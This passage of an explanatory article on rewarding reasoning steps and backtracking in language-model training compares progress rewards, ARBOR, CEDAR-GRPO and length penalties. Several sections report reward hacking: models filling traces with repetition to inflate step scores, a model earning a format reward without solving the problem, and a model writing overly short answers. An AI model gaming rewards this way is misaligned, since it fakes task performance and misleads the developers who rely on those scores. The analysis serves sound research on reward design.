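| Restate the question | Yes | 0 |
| Rule out C through a faulty test | No | −1/4 |

Earlier automated scorers often scored a step by the chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it. Setlur and colleagues point out that a harmful step in a promising solution can then score higher than a helpful step in an unpromising one.

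Scoring for correctness can also go wrong when a model backtracks. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a logic puzzle in which Qwen3-8B contradicts its own assumption and later correctly abandons it. (This is Huihan Li's group, not the Li and colleagues who altered training traces.) A scorer that grades each step accepted the contradiction and marked the retraction as the error. The scorer was trained on mathematics, so a logic puzzle was a hard test for it.

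The same study supports giving repeated checks almost no credit. When Qwen3-8B rechecked a result and nothing the result depended on had changed, the verdict changed less than 5% of the time.

### The score depends on who finishes the trace

Setlur and colleagues estimate the chance of success by having a model, which they call the prover, complete the solution many times from before the step and many times from after it. They then train a verifier to predict the difference in success rate. The credit for a dead end therefore depends on how much the information from it helps the prover.

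In the machine example, a prover that runs k more tests before naming a cause succeeds with probability (k + 1)/n when n causes remain, up to a maximum of 1. Ruling out A would then earn these credits:

| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names a cause at once | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Runs one more test first | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Runs two more tests first | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
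| Runs three more tests first | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The dead end gets no credit if the prover is too weak or too strong. Setlur and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general, and found that a good prover was often somewhat stronger than the model in training, such as one that picks the best of a few of that model's samples. Some weaker provers also helped.

The model in training is a poor choice of prover. Standard methods already compare a step with the model's average result, so using the same comparison as a bonus adds nothing to outcome reward. It can also make a useful dead end look bad. Suppose the model always runs one test and then guesses. Its chance of success is 1/2 before the test, because the test might find the cause, but only 1/3 after the test rules out A, so ruling out A would score −1/6.

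Estimates are also noisy. If a prover that guesses at once makes eight attempts from before the test and eight from after it, ruling out A would get negative credit about a quarter of the time. A trained verifier avoids running the prover for every step, but it can make systematic mistakes. If it accepts the model's own verdicts, a faulty test that rules out C gets a credit of 1/12 when it should get −1/4. Training would then encourage the model to reject causes confidently, with or without good grounds.

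### What progress rewards have achieved

Setlur and colleagues tested their method on mathematics with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Adding the progress score to outcome reward improved accuracy by more than 6% and required five to six times fewer training samples. Earlier automated step scores had improved on outcome-based scores by only 1–2%. But the comparison does not separate dead ends from ordinary forward steps, so most of the benefit could have come from better credit for the forward steps.

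Qu and colleagues adapted the idea to long reasoning traces. They divide a trace into stretches and give each a bonus based on how much it changes the model's chance of answering correctly if it had to stop there. The forced answer plays the role of the prover that names a cause at once, so a stretch that rules something out can earn credit even if the model hasn't yet found the answer.

They trained three models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. The accuracy gain over the starting model was two to three times as large as the gain from outcome reward alone, and the models used tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently. The ratio of gains doesn't measure the size of the improvement, since it can be high even when both gains are small. In a second experiment, with Llama 3.1 models trained to backtrack, the method was 1.6 to 1.7 times as token-efficient as outcome-based training. Of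 these results, this one comes closest to testing dead ends, and it suggests that the bonus can at least make backtracking less wasteful.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use a related score that never rewards a dead end. (This is Zheng Zhang's group, not the Zhang and colleagues who examined newly solved problems.) Their method, conditional reward modelling, estimates the probability h that a step makes the right answer unreachable, given that the trace was still sound before it. The step then earns log(1 − h), which is at most zero. A step with h = 0.01 loses 0.01, and one with h = 0.5 loses 0.69. A harmless dead end therefore loses almost nothing, but it also earns nothing for ruling out a cause.

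As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with this score, its use of reflective phrases per 1,000 tokens and its accuracy on MATH-500 both rose. As with DeepSeek's "aha moment", this doesn't show that reflection caused the improvement. With two rival step scores, reflection hardly increased and accuracy collapsed, but those models had begun to write long, repetitive text, which makes their low rate of reflection a poor comparison.

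The accuracy results are encouraging but noisy. The model trained with the step score solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 9 for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right (outcome reward). A model trained with both rewards solved 10, although combining them should have helped if each was useful. On MATH-500, which has far more problems, the scores were 77.8% with the step score, 76.2% with outcome reward and 80.4% with both.

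### Rewarding the use of evidence

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) studies abductive reasoning, finding the best explanation for some observations. Its reward averages three scores, none of which measures progress: whether the answer is right, how much of the evidence the reasoning accounts for, and whether the reasoning runs from evidence to explanation. A large language model judges the last two.

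Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained and then tested on 11 tasks outside the training set, including medical diagnosis and debugging. Their accuracy was on average 7.4 points higher than before training and 2.7 points higher than after training on correctness alone. Every model beat its correctness-only version on every task, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Backtracking increased although it was not part of the reward. In the one model whose traces were analysed, the backtracking score rose from 0.69 to 0.93 with training on correctness alone, and to 1.09 with the full reward, so more than half of the increase came without the extra scores. The measure of how often the model refuted rival explanations rose from 0.79 to 0.97 with correctness alone, and to 1.29 with the full reward.

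A model judge also produced these measurements, and Salimi and colleagues acknowledge a possible circularity, because training optimised the model to score well with a similar judge. Under the reward, a wrong answer that covers all the evidence and reasons in the approved direction scores 2/3, while a right answer that does neither scores 1/3. The direction score also gives zero to reasoning that assumes an explanation and checks whether it fits the evidence. The model ruled out cause A this way in the machine example, so the rule could discourage a good way to eliminate a hypothesis.

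### Why not reward backtracking directly?

None of the methods above rewards backtracking directly, because a model can easily produce text that only looks like backtracking. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each phrase such as "Wait, let me reconsider" earns 0.1. Ten such phrases would then earn as much as solving the problem, even if they had no effect on the answer. Most reflections already leave the answer unchanged, so the model wouldn't have to learn anything new to earn the extra points.

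None of these studies rewarded visible backtracking, so the evidence for this objection comes from similar rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the two rival step scores rose quickly while accuracy fell, as the models filled their traces with repetition. Taveekitworachai and colleagues' small model learned to get a format reward without attempting to solve the problem. Salimi and colleagues chose their two reasoning scores partly because other measures of a trace were easier to inflate with verbosity and hedging.

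A progress score is harder to exploit in this way if the estimates are accurate. The credits for successive steps add up to the final chance of success minus the initial one. If a model makes a deliberate mistake that lowers its chance from 50% to 20%, then corrects it and returns to 50%, the two steps earn −0.3 and +0.3. The detour earns nothing overall, and a length penalty makes its total reward negative. This protection is lost if the developer rewards increases in the chance of success but doesn't penalise decreases.

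A developer who wants a model to backtrack more can also teach it to do so before reinforcement learning, without changing the reward, as in the priming experiments on Countdown.

### What length-based rewards do to backtracking

Length penalties are already a common way to discourage dead ends, although they apply to all text. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them on models trained on R1's traces. (Wei Liu's group is different from the other Liu groups in earlier sections.) The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME.

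| Further training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| Answers over 8,192 tokens count as wrong | 24.8% | 4,465 |
| Answers over 4,096 tokens count as wrong | 19.2% | 2,481 |
| Bonus for right answers within 8,192 tokens | 31.5% | 6,589 |
| Bonus with a limit that adapts to difficulty | 34.2% | 5,750 |

The strict limits reduced accuracy, probably because they penalised long but successful searches as if they had failed. At the start of training, the 8,192-token limit cut off more than 45% of responses. The bonuses keep the full reward for a long correct answer and add to it for a shorter one.

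Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini label the behaviours in traces from a model trained with a variant of the adaptive bonus. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the labelled behaviours to just above 10%, while the shares of verification and of trying options one by one stayed about the same. The traces also became about two thirds shorter, so if the total number of behaviours fell in proportion to length, the model backtracked roughly a tenth as often per trace. Its AIME accuracy still rose slightly, from 28.9% to 31.5%.

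This is good evidence that the small model did not need most of its backtracking, but weaker evidence that the backtracking had been harmful, because the model also received further training on correct answers, which alone could have raised its accuracy. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the same kind of bonus cut tokens by 38% but lowered average accuracy by about 1 point.

Penalties can also remove useful search. The losses from strict limits were largest on the AIME, which was the hardest of the four benchmarks and had the longest original traces. Qu and colleagues warn that training a model to succeed in the fewest tokens can make it commit to an answer too early. Another common design rewards a trace for being shorter than others in its group. When Liu and colleagues tried this, accuracy on the training problems fell at first while the total reward rose, because the model had learned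 to write overly short answers.

### Penalising only branches without a verdict

A more selective penalty would exempt justified backtracking. Li and colleagues built ARBOR, a system that converts each trace into a tree with a branch for each hypothesis. On logic grids, the Game of 24 and planning problems, a program can check whether a correct solution is still reachable from a branch. They used this check to tell whether each switch abandoned a workable branch or a dead end.

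About half of the switches that a keyword list flagged as premature left a branch that could no longer lead to a solution. Penalising every switch would suppress justified backtracking about as often as premature switching. A penalty on all dead ends would be even broader. In traces that reached an answer, Qwen3-8B spent 43% of its tokens on steps that couldn't lead to a correct solution but involved none of the study's defined failures, and much of this is a normal part of searching.

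They propose keeping the existing decoding-time penalty on words such as "alternatively", but applying it only until the model reaches a conclusion about the current branch. In the machine example, the model would be penalised for switching to cause B halfway through testing cause A, but not after ruling A out. They haven't tested this proposal, and their own results give several reasons for caution.

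Premature switches are hard to identify, even with the tree. Expert reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as abandoning workable ideas, compared with 27% of those flagged by the keyword list. Abandoning a workable branch was also barely associated with wrong answers. It mostly added text, typically about a fifth of the trace before the model returned to the branch, if it returned at all.

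Qwen3-8B also rejected some branches that would have worked. Depending on the task, it returned to these in at most 21% of cases, compared with 22–71% for branches it had left without a verdict. These false rejections typically wasted more than a third of the trace, but the proposed penalty would exempt them. If a developer used the same rule as a training reward, the model could also learn to avoid the penalty by writing "that doesn't work" before each switch.

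Li and colleagues suggest penalising repeated operations instead of every token after the first answer. This would penalise the second test of cause A but not the first. It would probably reduce token use only slightly, at least for Qwen3-8B. They examined 441 traces that ran out of tokens on questions the model had finished in another attempt. Removing all the repetition would have freed enough tokens for only 2% of these traces to finish.
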